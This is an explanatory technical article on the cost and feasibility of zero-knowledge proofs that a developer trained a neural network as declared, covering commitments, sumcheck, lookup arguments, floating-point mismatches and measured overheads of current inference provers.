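# Cost and feasibility of zero-knowledge proofs of neural network training

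## What would a zero-knowledge proof of training prove?

A zero-knowledge proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a developer trained an AI model in a declared way. An outsider can check it without seeing the model or the training data. Training sets a neural network's weights (also called parameters), the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. A large language model has billions of them. Cryptographers have studied zero-knowledge proofs since the 1980s, and in principle such a proof can cover any computation, including training. But making the proof takes far more computing than the training itself, so it is an open question whether the idea can work for the largest models.

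Much of the interest comes from regulation. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and the company that trained the model calculates that amount. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let these companies use any estimation method, as long as the result is, in their "best judgement", accurate to within 30%. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines, but tests on a finished model do not show how much compute or which data went into it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes self-reporting requirements in the EU, the US and China, and warns that they do not replace external verification. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) states that no technical means exists to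 check a developer's claims about its data, procedure or compute.

A developer could let an auditor look at everything, but Policharla (2024), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, a research summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, expects companies to refuse this, and adds that auditors are typically for-profit firms paid by the companies they audit. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes the problems with other approaches. A developer could publish the data, the random seed and the final weights so that anyone can replay the training, but then nothing stays secret. Secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute jointly on inputs they hide from each other, keeps the secrets. But training one eight-layer image network this way could take 5 petabytes of network traffic, by a back-of-the-envelope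 estimate, if the protocol has to withstand cheating participants.

### A committed network and one claimed output

The vocabulary is easiest to learn on a network small enough to compute by hand, such as one with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit multiplies the inputs by 2 and 1 and adds the results. The second does the same with 1 and −4. Each hidden unit replaces a negative total with zero. The output unit multiplies the two hidden values by 2 and 5 and adds the results. For the input (3, 1), the hidden totals are 7 and −1, the −1 becomes 0, and the output is 14.

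The developer is the prover and an auditor is the verifier. The developer wants to convince the auditor that its network outputs 14 on this input without revealing the six weights.

The developer starts by publishing a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights. One way to make it is to hash the weights together with a secret random number. A hash function turns any data into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string. A commitment must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that the developer cannot later open it to different data (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*). The random number is needed for hiding, because without it the auditor could hash every plausible set of six small integers until one matched.

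For long lists, such as training datasets, developers use a Merkle tree. They hash every entry, then hash the hashes in pairs, and repeat the pairing until a single value, the Merkle root, remains. To open one entry, the prover reveals it and the neighbouring hash at each level below the root. That takes three hashes for a list of eight entries and about thirty for a list of a billion.

The developer then writes the claim as equations, starting with "3 times the first weight plus the second weight equals the first hidden total" and ending with the equation for the output of 14. Another condition requires the six weights to match the published commitment. The auditor knows the input, the output, the commitment and the form of the equations. The secret values that satisfy all these conditions (the weights, the hidden totals and the random number) are called the *witness*, and the proof shows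 that the developer knows a witness.

Such a proof has to be complete, so that an honest developer can always produce one that the auditor accepts. It also has to be sound: a developer with a false claim must fail except with negligible probability, say 2⁻¹²⁸. Suppose the developer claims an output of 15. Finding weights that give 15 is easy, but they will not match the commitment. The word "knows" matters here. Some other set of numbers with the same hash may well exist, so a proof that suitable weights merely *exist* could be worthless; the developer has to show that it holds them. (Strictly, soundness of this kind holds only against a prover with limited computing power, and cryptographers then speak of an argument and not a proof. Most of the literature ignores the distinction in its names.)

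Zero knowledge means that the auditor learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true. The claim itself can still reveal information. Here, the auditor learns from it that the network has two layers and maps (3, 1) to 14, and with enough such outputs could work out a good deal about the weights. The system that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built also hides the weights but reveals the architecture. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to keep the architecture private too, using a separate commitment.

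The last property is succinctness, which means that the size of the proof and the time to check it grow more slowly than the computation. This doesn't help with six weights, since the auditor could redo the sum faster than read the proof, but with billions of weights it lets a regulator with modest hardware check a company with a large cluster.

### From one forward pass to a whole run

The small network turned (3, 1) into 14 in a forward pass. A proof of inference covers one forward pass, though some newer systems cover a whole generated text at once (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). A training step includes a forward pass and two more parts.

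Suppose the training data give 10 as the right answer for (3, 1), so the network's output of 14 is too high by 4. The backward pass works out how much each weight contributed to this error. For the output weights, it multiplies the error by the hidden values, 7 and 0, which gives gradients of 28 and 0. It also passes the error back through the output weights, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 for the first hidden unit and 4 × 5 = 20 for the second. The 20 becomes zero because the second unit was switched off. Multiplying the 8 by the inputs gives gradients of 24 and 8 for the first unit's weights. The optimiser update then moves each weight a little against its gradient. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights 2, 1 and 2 become 1.76, 0.92 and 1.72, the other three don't change, and the network now outputs about 10.66 instead of 14.

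Real training does this for a large batch of examples at once, and most optimisers also carry a memory of past gradients from step to step. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write the step as a function f that takes the current weights θᵢ, the optimiser state sᵢ and a data batch dᵢ, and returns the next weights and state:

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

Their own system replays occasional steps and is not a zero-knowledge proof, but the notation shows why a proof of training must link each step to the one before. A valid proof of step 501 shows that the new weights follow from the old ones, but not where the old ones came from. A developer could prove steps 1 to 500 honestly, train for a week on undeclared data, and then prove steps 501 to 1,000 honestly from the resulting weights. To prevent this, the commitment to the weights and optimiser state at the end of each step must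 be the same as the commitment at the start of the next.

In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) compose the proofs for individual training steps recursively, so that the proof after each step also certifies all earlier steps. The auditor can then check one proof instead of a separate proof for every step, and the proof's size and checking time do not depend on the number of steps. The prover still has to do the proving work for every step.

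Randomness is a further complication, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, lists it among the reasons training is harder to prove than inference. Training often starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, and a developer who controls these "random" choices could pick ones that suit it. The choices therefore have to come from a source the developer does not control, or at least be fixed in advance.

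How much arithmetic would the whole chain cover? For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or fragment of a word), there is a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives the rule from about 2 FLOP per parameter per token for the forward pass (one multiplication and one addition) and about twice that for the backward pass. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, explains that the backward pass takes twice as much computation because it does two jobs, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds the gradients of the weights and the other passes the error back to the previous layer, as in the small example.

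In an example from the European Commission's guidelines, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Training Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which by the same formula implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. A single forward pass of Llama 3.1 over a 2,048-token prompt takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so a full proof of its training would cover around 20 billion times as much arithmetic as a proof of that pass.

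The rule leaves out the usually small part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. It also needs adjusting for other kinds of training. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model first generates answers and then learns from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two extra forward passes for each generated token, one to produce it and one through a reference model, which raises the factor from 6 to about 10.

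### Three statements that are easy to confuse

In the literature and in policy discussions, "the developer trained this model as declared" can mean at least three claims, which need very different proofs.

The most demanding claim is that *the whole run went as declared*, from the starting weights to the final ones. In the protocol of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the developer commits to the dataset, takes the order of the examples from a public source of randomness, proves that it ran gradient descent correctly, one batch at a time, and publishes a commitment to the final weights. It can then answer further questions about the committed data and weights, such as whether the training set contained a particular copyrighted work, with a separate proof for each answer. The protocol cannot show that the data is trustworthy. If someone has poisoned the dataset to plant a hidden behaviour, the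 proof will still confirm that the developer trained on it.

Proving that *the finished model has a stated property* takes much less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on text that the auditor supplies. The name can cause confusion, because "PoT" stands for "proof of training". Xia and colleagues point out that the amount of computation does not depend on the number of training steps, which is because the proof does not cover those steps. A developer who had trained on forbidden data, or had stolen the weights, could produce the same proof. Conversely, a training run can go exactly as declared and still produce a bad model.

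A proof could also show that *the run used no more than a stated amount of compute*, which matters for laws that set compute thresholds. If the whole run is proved, the FLOP count can be calculated from the architecture and the number of tokens, but it is complete only if the starting weights were untrained. A developer could secretly train a model for months and commit to the result as its "initial" weights. The total would then be far too low even if every later step were honest. This is why Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include a separate proof at initialisation.

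A second gap is harder to close with cryptography. The developer makes all the commitments itself, so it could commit to a small, internally consistent training run while the cluster runs something else. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues worry about such "phantom computations" and propose that a device the auditor trusts should record hashes of the traffic between machines. Even then, a proof about one cluster can't rule out a second cluster the auditor doesn't know about.

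### The formal definition, and what counts as overhead

The formal notion of a zero-knowledge proof of training comes from Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, the 2023 paper that Policharla's summary describes. It concerns the whole run. They start from a public learning algorithm C that takes data and randomness and returns a model, so that model = C(data, rand). A proof of training then consists of three procedures:

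- Commit(data, rand) returns a commitment σ to the data and the randomness.
- Prove(data, rand) returns the model, a commitment σ′ to the model, and a proof π.
- Verify(σ, σ′, π) returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject).

Correctness requires that Verify always accepts an honest run. Soundness requires that no efficient cheater, even one who knows the data and the randomness, can get Verify to accept a model other than the one C produces, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge requires a simulator, an algorithm that sees neither the data nor the model but produces commitments and proofs that nobody can tell from real ones, which means the real ones leak nothing about either.

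The definition also sets efficiency targets. If training takes time T, the proof's length must grow more slowly than T, and the prover's work may grow no faster than T log T. The verifier's work may grow in proportion to T, so an auditor could in principle need as long to check the proof as it takes to train the model. Abbaszadeh and colleagues aim for much faster verification.

Garg and colleagues assume that the developer made the commitment σ honestly, from the real data and randomness. They suggest ways to check this separately, such as having the source of the data sign it and letting the verifier supply the randomness. A regulator who distrusts the developer needs these additional checks.

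The *overhead* of a proof is the machine time needed to make it divided by the machine time needed for the plain computation, with the hardware stated for both. Overhead depends heavily on the baseline. Garg and colleagues, who use nearly the same ratio, tested a proof of training for logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network. Its overhead was roughly 4,000 against ordinary training and roughly 370 against training in the slower arithmetic that the proof requires. Differences in hardware can distort the ratio just as much, for example when the proof ran on a GPU and the baseline on a single processor core. Overhead is also different from the slowdown of the training run itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their design to slow training by only a few percent, but that figure leaves out the work of generating the proofs.

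## Why does proving a neural network computation cost more than running it?

Proving a neural network computation has a high overhead because the prover has to work in slow arithmetic, commit to huge amounts of data and prove many awkward non-linear functions. For training, the mismatch between the exact integers that proofs use and the rounded numbers that GPUs use adds to the overhead. The overhead doesn't come from matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a large network. Proof systems handle that part best, because showing that a matrix product is correct takes far fewer operations than computing it.

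### One matrix product, checked three ways

The small network's first layer multiplies its inputs by a 2×2 matrix of weights, A, with rows (2, 1) and (1, −4). Two inputs, (3, 1) and (2, 1), form the columns of a matrix B, which has rows (3, 2) and (1, 1). The product C = AB has rows (7, 5) and (−1, −2). Its first column holds the hidden totals 7 and −1 from before.

A proof system does its arithmetic in a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. It replaces every result with its remainder after division by p. With p = 101, −4 becomes 97 and −1 becomes 100, but the example keeps minus signs where possible because they are easier to read.

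The obvious way to check a matrix product is to redo every multiplication. Two n×n matrices require n³ multiplications, which is 8 in this example and about 4.4 trillion for n = 16,384, the width of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A proof with a constraint for each multiplication would take at least as much work as the original computation, and in practice far more.

Freivalds' test takes much less computation. The verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For example, if r = (4, 7), then Br = (26, 11), and both A(Br) and Cr equal (63, −18). If the prover had written 8 instead of 7 in the first entry of C, the first entry of Cr would be 67 instead of 63, and the verifier would reject. This false matrix would pass only if the first entry of r were 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance. In general, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1 divided by the size of the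 field.

The test takes three matrix-vector products, or 3n² multiplications. For the 2×2 example that is 12, more than the 8 needed to recompute the matrix product. For n = 16,384 it is about 0.8 billion, compared with 4.4 trillion to recompute.

As described, though, the verifier has to hold the matrices, and the developer wants to hide them. Most provers for large models therefore use *sumcheck*, an interactive method that reduces a claim about a large sum to a claim about one random point. It starts by turning each matrix into a polynomial that gives the matrix entries when its variables are 0 or 1:

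A(x, k) = 2 − x − k − 4xk
B(k, y) = 3 − 2k − y + ky
C(x, y) = 7 − 8x − 2y + xy

For example, A(1, 1) = −4, the entry in the second row and second column. The polynomials also have values everywhere else in the field, and C = AB means that C(x, y) = A(x, 0)·B(0, y) + A(x, 1)·B(1, y) for every x and y. The check then runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks a random point, say x = 5 and y = 4. The prover opens its commitment to C there and gets C(5, 4) = −21, which is 80 in the field.
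2. The prover sends the polynomial p(k) = A(5, k)·B(k, 4) = 3 + 15k − 42k². The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 3 − 24 = −21.
3. The verifier picks a random k, say 2, and computes p(2) = −135, which is 67 in the field. The prover opens A(5, 2) = 56 and B(2, 4) = 3. Their product is 168, which is also 67.

Suppose the prover had again committed to an 8 in place of the 7. Then C(5, 4) would be −9, and the correctly computed polynomial, which sums to −21, would fail in step 2. To pass, the prover would have to send a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree in at most two places, so at most 2 of the 101 possible values of k would fail to expose the error. The first random point has a similarly small chance of hiding it. Real systems use much larger fields, or repeat the random choices, to make these chances negligible.

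The sum over k has more terms for larger matrices. Sumcheck halves the number of terms in each round, so it takes 14 rounds when n = 16,384. The verifier sees only one opened value from each matrix.

The prover's work also stays small. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) uses a version in which the work for multiplying an n×m matrix by an m×k matrix grows with nm + mk, the number of entries in the two matrices. The usual implementation needs about four field multiplications per entry, and *zkGPT* reduces this to roughly one addition, mostly by skipping zeros and exploiting the small size of the entries. Sumcheck by itself is not zero-knowledge (ZKProof, 2020). The coefficients 3, 15 and −42 depend on the secret weights, so a private proof has to mask them with random values.

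### Slow arithmetic and large commitments

A multiplication in the field takes more work than a multiplication in ordinary neural network computation. AI chips have units called tensor cores for multiplying matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use field elements of about 256 bits. Each element fills eight 32-bit words, so multiplying two of them the simple way takes 64 small multiplications, and the prover must then reduce the result to its remainder. Newer systems use fields of 31 to 64 bits, which make multiplication much faster. But as Xia and colleagues describe, GPU provers run almost entirely on the chip's ordinary integer units, and until very recently they left the tensor cores idle.

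Commitments add to the prover's work. Sumcheck ends with the prover opening committed matrices at a random point, which requires a stronger commitment than a plain hash. One family of schemes encodes the data with an error-correcting code and builds a Merkle tree over the result. Another computes a weighted sum of millions of points on an elliptic curve. Either way, the prover has to process every committed number. In one example that Xia and colleagues cite, committing to 2²⁸ numbers and proving a value took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. A single 16,384 × 16,384 weight matrix has that many entries.

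The prover can commit to fixed weights once and reuse the commitment. For LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the base model unchanged, Xia and colleagues found that opening the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model took the same time for 64 tokens as for 2,048. Opening the intermediate values took almost nine times as long for the longer text. Full training loses most of this saving because every weight changes at every step, so the prover has to commit to all of them again.

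### Lookup tables for everything that is not a sum or a product

Finite-field arithmetic lacks the real-valued square roots and exponentials used by transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Softmax turns scores into probabilities with exponentials and a division, and normalisation divides a layer's values by their typical size, which involves a square root. GELU is a smooth version of the small network's rule that negative totals become zero. Even that simpler rule is awkward, since a field has no negative numbers. To find the sign of a value, a circuit can split it into bits, which takes roughly one constraint per bit. *Bionetta* (2025) cuts this from b constraints to b/w for a b-bit value by looking up w bits at a time. With 8-bit pieces, a 32-bit value would take 4 constraints instead of 32.

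*Lookup arguments* are the general tool here. The prover and verifier agree on a table that pairs every allowed input with its output, and the prover shows that each pair it used appears in the table. For 16-bit inputs, the table has 65,536 rows. The computation required depends on the size of the table and the number of lookups.

Qu and colleagues have the prover supply the result of each division or square root, and the proof only checks it. To show that 17 divided by 5 is 3 in whole numbers, the prover supplies 3 and the remainder 2. The proof then checks that 5 × 3 + 2 = 17 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 4. The second condition is a range check, which is again a lookup. Matrix products need the same kind of check, because multiplying two fixed-point numbers with 8 binary digits after the point gives a number with 16, and the prover has to round it back to 8 and prove that it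 rounded correctly. Range tables can need more than 2³² rows, but the lookup scheme that Qu and colleagues use can replace such a table with two of 65,536 rows each.

Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, tested nine language models to see how large the tables need to be. Tables with 16-bit inputs worked well for small models but failed badly for several larger ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose about 1,500-fold. The problem came from the square root in the normalisation. At one place in the network, its inputs ranged from 0 to about 65,461, so neighbouring rows of the table were about 1 apart, and the table treated 66% of the inputs as zero. Using 24-bit inputs for this function alone restored the model almost completely.

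Larger lookup tables can make proving slower. When Yoon and colleagues used 24-bit tables instead of 16-bit ones for both GELU and the softmax exponential in GPT-2, a small model, proving took 2.6 times as long. Shrinking the tables from 16 bits to 8 saved almost no time, because the number of lookups stayed the same and the 16-bit tables had accounted for only a small part of the proving time.

Jo (2026) argues in *A Separation Principle for Lookup-Based zkML* that choosing a simpler activation function cannot save much proving work in an important class of lookup arguments. In these, the prover represents each lookup as a list with a 1 at the row it used and 0 everywhere else. The work per lookup depends on which rows the prover used, not on the values stored in them, so GELU takes as much work per lookup as any other function with the same inputs, however simple. A function with a neat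 mathematical structure can only reduce the work of handling the table itself, which the prover does once per proof. A designer can still change the width of the inputs, and Jo used this to reduce proving time without changing any results. The argument covers one family of lookup schemes, so it doesn't rule out a more efficient method of a different kind.

### Memory, and which cost is largest

During a normal forward pass, a GPU can discard most intermediate values as soon as it has used them, but a prover needs them because they are part of the witness. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover that Xia and colleagues examined allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because it handles one layer at a time.

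Memory mainly limits what can be proved, rather than how fast. Xia and colleagues found that moving data took at most 8% of the proving time, but a LoRA step on a 13-billion-parameter model needed 45 gigabytes at once, so it could not run on a 40-gigabyte card. Ordinary server memory can run out too. For a model with only 0.27 billion parameters, another prover's memory use rose from 60 gigabytes at 64 tokens to 260 gigabytes at 1,024.

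Engineers could not make proofs fast by removing a single bottleneck, because different systems spend their time on different steps. In the LoRA prover, opening commitments took 47% of the time for short inputs and 26% for long ones, while lookups took 27% to 39%. In an inference prover, computing the witness took 44% of the time for the longer of two prompts. Sumcheck took 80% to 85% of the time in a third system, which proved a single transformer block. In a fourth, making the commitments took the most time, at 56%. If a new chip made any one of these steps instantaneous, most of the systems would speed up by about a factor of two at most, though the one that relies heavily on sumcheck would gain more.

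### Joining proofs, and circuits against virtual machines

Splitting the work into layers solves the memory problem and lets separate machines work on the layers at the same time, but it produces many separate proofs. These can be combined through *recursion*. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the prover can create a new proof that it checked two earlier proofs and that both passed. The new proof also shows that the output commitment of one layer equals the input commitment of the next. The prover repeats this in pairs until one proof remains for the whole network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect this final proof to be about 200 kilobytes.

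Recursion keeps all of the original proving work and adds the work of proving the checks. Hashing often makes up much of a check, so the choice of hash function matters a great deal. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one call of SHA-256, the standard hash function, takes about 7,500 constraints, while one call of Poseidon, which cryptographers designed for finite fields, takes about 75.

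Designers also have to choose between a specialised circuit and a *zkVM*, a general-purpose virtual machine that produces a proof that a program ran correctly. A specialised circuit contains the equations for one kind of computation, such as a transformer layer, and can use sumcheck for its matrix products. However, somebody has to build it, and a new architecture may need new parts. A zkVM can run an ordinary program, but the proof has to account for every instruction, including those that only move data or count through a loop.

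The difference is large for floating-point arithmetic. One multiply-add (multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total) takes about 1,000 processor cycles when a zkVM emulates it in software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want to add *precompiles*, purpose-built circuits that a program inside the zkVM can call for the heavy arithmetic, while the general machine handles the bookkeeping. They estimate that a precompile would need about 90 constraints for the same operation. That is about an elevenfold saving if one counts a cycle as equal to a constraint, as they do, though the two units are not quite the same.

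### Exact integers against rounded numbers

GPUs mostly compute with floating-point numbers, not the whole numbers assumed so far. In a typical training run, they multiply numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format with about 8 significant binary digits, and add the products in FP32, a 32-bit format with 24. After each operation, the GPU rounds the result to the nearest number that the format can hold.

This makes the order of additions matter. Above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), FP32 can hold only even numbers at first. Consider the sum of 16,777,216, 1 and 1:

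(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216
16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

In the first line, each 1 disappears when the GPU rounds. Rounded addition is not *associative*. The effect is usually tiny, but according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), it is large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that existing tools produce for neural networks. On GPUs, thousands of threads add numbers in parallel and programmers typically cannot control the order, so the same program can give different results on the same machine. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a basic mismatch between numerical computing and proof systems.

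Freivalds' test checks whether C = AB by comparing Cr with A(Br), and floating-point rounding can make it reject an honest result. Let A be the single row (1, 1, 1) and B the single column (16,777,216, 1, 1). An honest GPU that adds from left to right in FP32 returns C = 16,777,216, because rounding drops both 1s. If the verifier picks r = 3, then Cr = 50,331,648. But Br = (50,331,648, 3, 3), and FP32 holds only multiples of 4 in this range, so adding each 3 raises the total by 4 and A(Br) comes to 50,331,656. The two values differ by 8, so the verifier rejects the result.

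Checking the result with exact integer arithmetic does not help because the GPU did not return the exact product, 16,777,218. Sumcheck has the same problem because it also relies on exact equations. If the verifier ignored small differences, a dishonest developer could hide small changes in them.

The common response is to convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic and prove that version's computation. Each number becomes an integer times a fixed scale. With a scale of 1/256, for instance, 0.37 becomes 95, which stands for about 0.371. The prover can then use sumcheck and lookups as described.

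Yoon and colleagues compared proofs using integer and floating-point arithmetic for the matrix products in one block of Qwen2.5-14B, for a single token. The integer proof took 95 seconds. The floating-point proof would have taken an estimated 34 hours, around 1,280 times as long, and used 73 to 139 times as much memory. They proved eight columns of each floating-point product and scaled up. The floating-point version did not use techniques like sumcheck, so the gap reflects the proof method as well as the number format.

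In the same tests, converting weights to 8-bit integers worked fairly well, but most models needed 12 to 14 bits for the activations, the values that pass between layers. In a 31-bit field, even a single product of two 16-bit numbers can be too large and wrap around. The prover then has to split each number across several field elements, which sharply increases the computation required.

A more basic objection is that the proof covers the fixed-point copy, not the model that the GPU ran. For inference, the provider can simply serve the fixed-point copy. *Sable* (2026) moves in this direction by specifying every rounding in the function it proves, although it is not yet zero-knowledge. Training is harder because a fixed-point replay of a floating-point run would produce slightly different weights after the first step, and the second step would start from those weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and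 colleagues regard this mismatch as unacceptable for training, where the purpose is to show which operations the GPUs performed. A developer could instead train in integers from the start, and Freivalds' test would work directly with 8-bit multiplication and 32-bit totals. However, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model trained entirely this way.

**Encoding the floating-point rules.** The alternative is to write the rounding rules themselves as constraints. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a string of significant digits called the mantissa. To check one multiply-add, the circuit splits each input into these parts, multiplies the mantissas and adds the exponents. It then lines the product up with the running total, adds them, and checks that the result is the correctly rounded one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the multiplication at 30 to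 50 constraints and the addition with rounding at 40 to 60. Their working figure is 90 for both together, with a plausible range of 50 to 150. Nobody has measured it yet. They estimate the other operations as follows:

| Operation | Constraints | Where a transformer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 multiplication and FP32 addition | about 90 | matrix products |
| BF16 table lookup | about 15 | GELU and similar functions, and their derivatives |
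| FP32 exponential | about 250 | softmax, loss |
| FP32 logarithm | about 250 | loss |
| FP32 square root | about 200 | normalisation, optimiser |
| FP32 division | about 200 | normalisation, optimiser |

A multiply-add needs relatively few constraints, but multiply-adds account for nearly all of the proving work because there are so many of them. The shortcuts no longer work, so the prover's work again grows as n³ for n × n matrices. Multiplying 2,048 tokens by one 16,384 × 16,384 weight matrix takes about 5.5 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds and hence about 5 × 10¹³ constraints. At a million constraints per second per GPU, the speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, one GPU would need about a year and a half to prove this single product, which a modern GPU computes in a few milliseconds. Their design avoids most of this work by proving only randomly chosen entries.

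They also considered converting floating-point numbers to very long exact integers so that Freivalds' test would apply again. Each number would then occupy many field elements, and each operation would take about 121 times as much computation. A second pass would still have to check the GPU's rounding.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives each operation in inference its own rule for how much rounding to accept. The provider can keep running the model in BF16 or even 8-bit floating point. In tests with five models, the rules rejected none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix arithmetic. These tests don't show what a dishonest provider could do within the permitted rounding. Bitan and colleagues note that if the prover can choose the direction of every small error, someone has to work out how large the combined error could become. They call this an inherent challenge for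 machine-learning proofs.

### Sumcheck with a tolerance

Bitan and colleagues propose a version of sumcheck that accepts approximate numbers. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) differs from the claimed value by less than a tolerance δ, instead of requiring the two to be equal. The protocol then guarantees, with some probability, that the prover's claim is within a larger distance Δ of the true sum.

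Allowing a tolerance δ in sumcheck lets a prover cheat in a way the exact protocol does not. In the exact protocol, a cheating prover escapes detection only if a false polynomial equals the true one at a random point. With a tolerance, the false polynomial can also come close, so a prover that starts with a large error can shrink it a little in each round until it falls below δ. Bitan and colleagues limit this with results from approximation theory, which show that a low-degree polynomial cannot be large somewhere and tiny almost everywhere else. A random point is therefore unlikely to shrink the error by much, and very unlikely to do so round after round.

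The guarantee requires a lot of precision. For the product of two vectors with 2³⁰ entries each, Δ has to be 2¹¹¹ times as large as δ for the verifier to catch a false claim even half the time. Reducing the failure rate to 2⁻³⁰ raises the factor to 2²²⁷. If δ had to cover ordinary FP32 rounding, Δ would be too large for the guarantee to be useful. So the prover has to redo the sum with well over 100 extra bits of precision. Bitan and colleagues point out that 111 bits fit in two additional 64-bit words and that ordinary floating-point hardware can do such arithmetic in pieces, which may still be faster than working in a large finite field. They have not built an implementation to test this.

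The 2025 analysis also leaves two theoretical gaps. It does not cover GKR, the method large-model provers use to chain sumchecks from layer to layer through a whole circuit, and there is no suitable commitment scheme that stays sound when the opened values are approximate. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) have since closed the first gap in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*. They prove that an approximate form of GKR works for layered circuits of additions and multiplications, with a precision that grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They also give a zero-knowledge version, but in that version the amount of data the prover sends grows almost in proportion to the hidden input, so a proof with billions of secret weights would not be succinct.

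An approximate proof shows that a result is close to the mathematically exact one. This may be enough for an auditor checking a single matrix product. Over many thousands of training steps, however, the small permitted errors could accumulate, or a prover could steer them. Neither paper analyses training.

### What the backward pass and the optimiser add

Training uses the same kinds of operations as inference, but more of them. For each forward matrix product C = AB, the backward pass adds two more, GBᵀ and AᵀG, each with the same number of multiplications. Here G is the gradient of C, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The prover must therefore prove three matrix products instead of one. It also needs lookup tables for the derivatives of functions like GELU, and the witness must also include all the gradients.

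Next comes the optimiser. Adam, a common choice, keeps two running averages for every weight w. One, m, averages the gradient g, and the other, v, averages its square. Leaving out a correction for the first steps, the update is:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
w ← w − η·m / (√v + ε)

Here β₁, β₂, η and ε are fixed settings. The last line needs a square root and a division for every weight, which take about 400 constraints in the floating-point encoding. If the prover encodes every multiply-add, a weight applied to 2,048 tokens takes part in about 6,100 of them per step. Those need about 550,000 constraints, so Adam adds less than 0.1%. With sumcheck, the matrix products take so much less work that the per-weight operations are a far larger share of the total.

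Adam also works poorly with fixed-point numbers because it squares gradients. A gradient of 0.00001 has a square of 10⁻¹⁰, which a format with 16 binary digits after the point rounds to zero. The prover therefore needs more digits for v than for most other values, which requires larger range checks and possibly a larger field.

Finally, at each step the prover has to commit to a new w, m and v for every parameter, which is about 1.2 trillion numbers for a model with 405 billion parameters.

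Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that, as of June 2026, nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a complete language model in native floating-point arithmetic. They consider producing such a proof the riskiest part of their plan, and their first target is a model with one million parameters.

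## How much overhead do inference proofs measure?

The fastest provers for large language models now take roughly 40 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, down from thousands of times as much in 2024. They prove only the forward pass, not the gradients or the optimiser. But their figures come from complete proofs of real models, whereas the constraint counts for floating-point training are still estimates.

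### From GPT-2 to 13 billion parameters

The earliest provers for neural networks handled small image classifiers. ZKML, from 2024, translates a model into a circuit for Halo2, a general-purpose proof system, and searches for an efficient layout of that circuit. This approach works for many kinds of network. The systems that later proved larger language models instead use proofs designed around the transformer's operations.

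zkLLM, also from 2024, uses sumcheck for the matrix products, a lookup argument for the non-linear functions and a separate protocol for attention. In its largest test, as *Sable* recounts, it proved a forward pass of LLaMA-2-13B over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on one A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. It also needed 986 seconds to commit to the weights, once per model. The plain forward pass takes about 2 × 13 × 10⁹ × 2,048 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹³ FLOP. An A100 running at half its peak speed would finish that in about a third of a second, so the overhead was somewhere around 2,400, not counting the commitment.

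zkGPT, which Qu and colleagues published in 2025, targets much smaller models and runs on an ordinary processor. It proves GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, in about 22 seconds.

A model generates text one token at a time, and each one takes a forward pass that depends on the tokens before it, so a proof of one pass doesn't cover a whole reply. DeepProve (2026) covers all the generated tokens, at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a more recent open model from Google.

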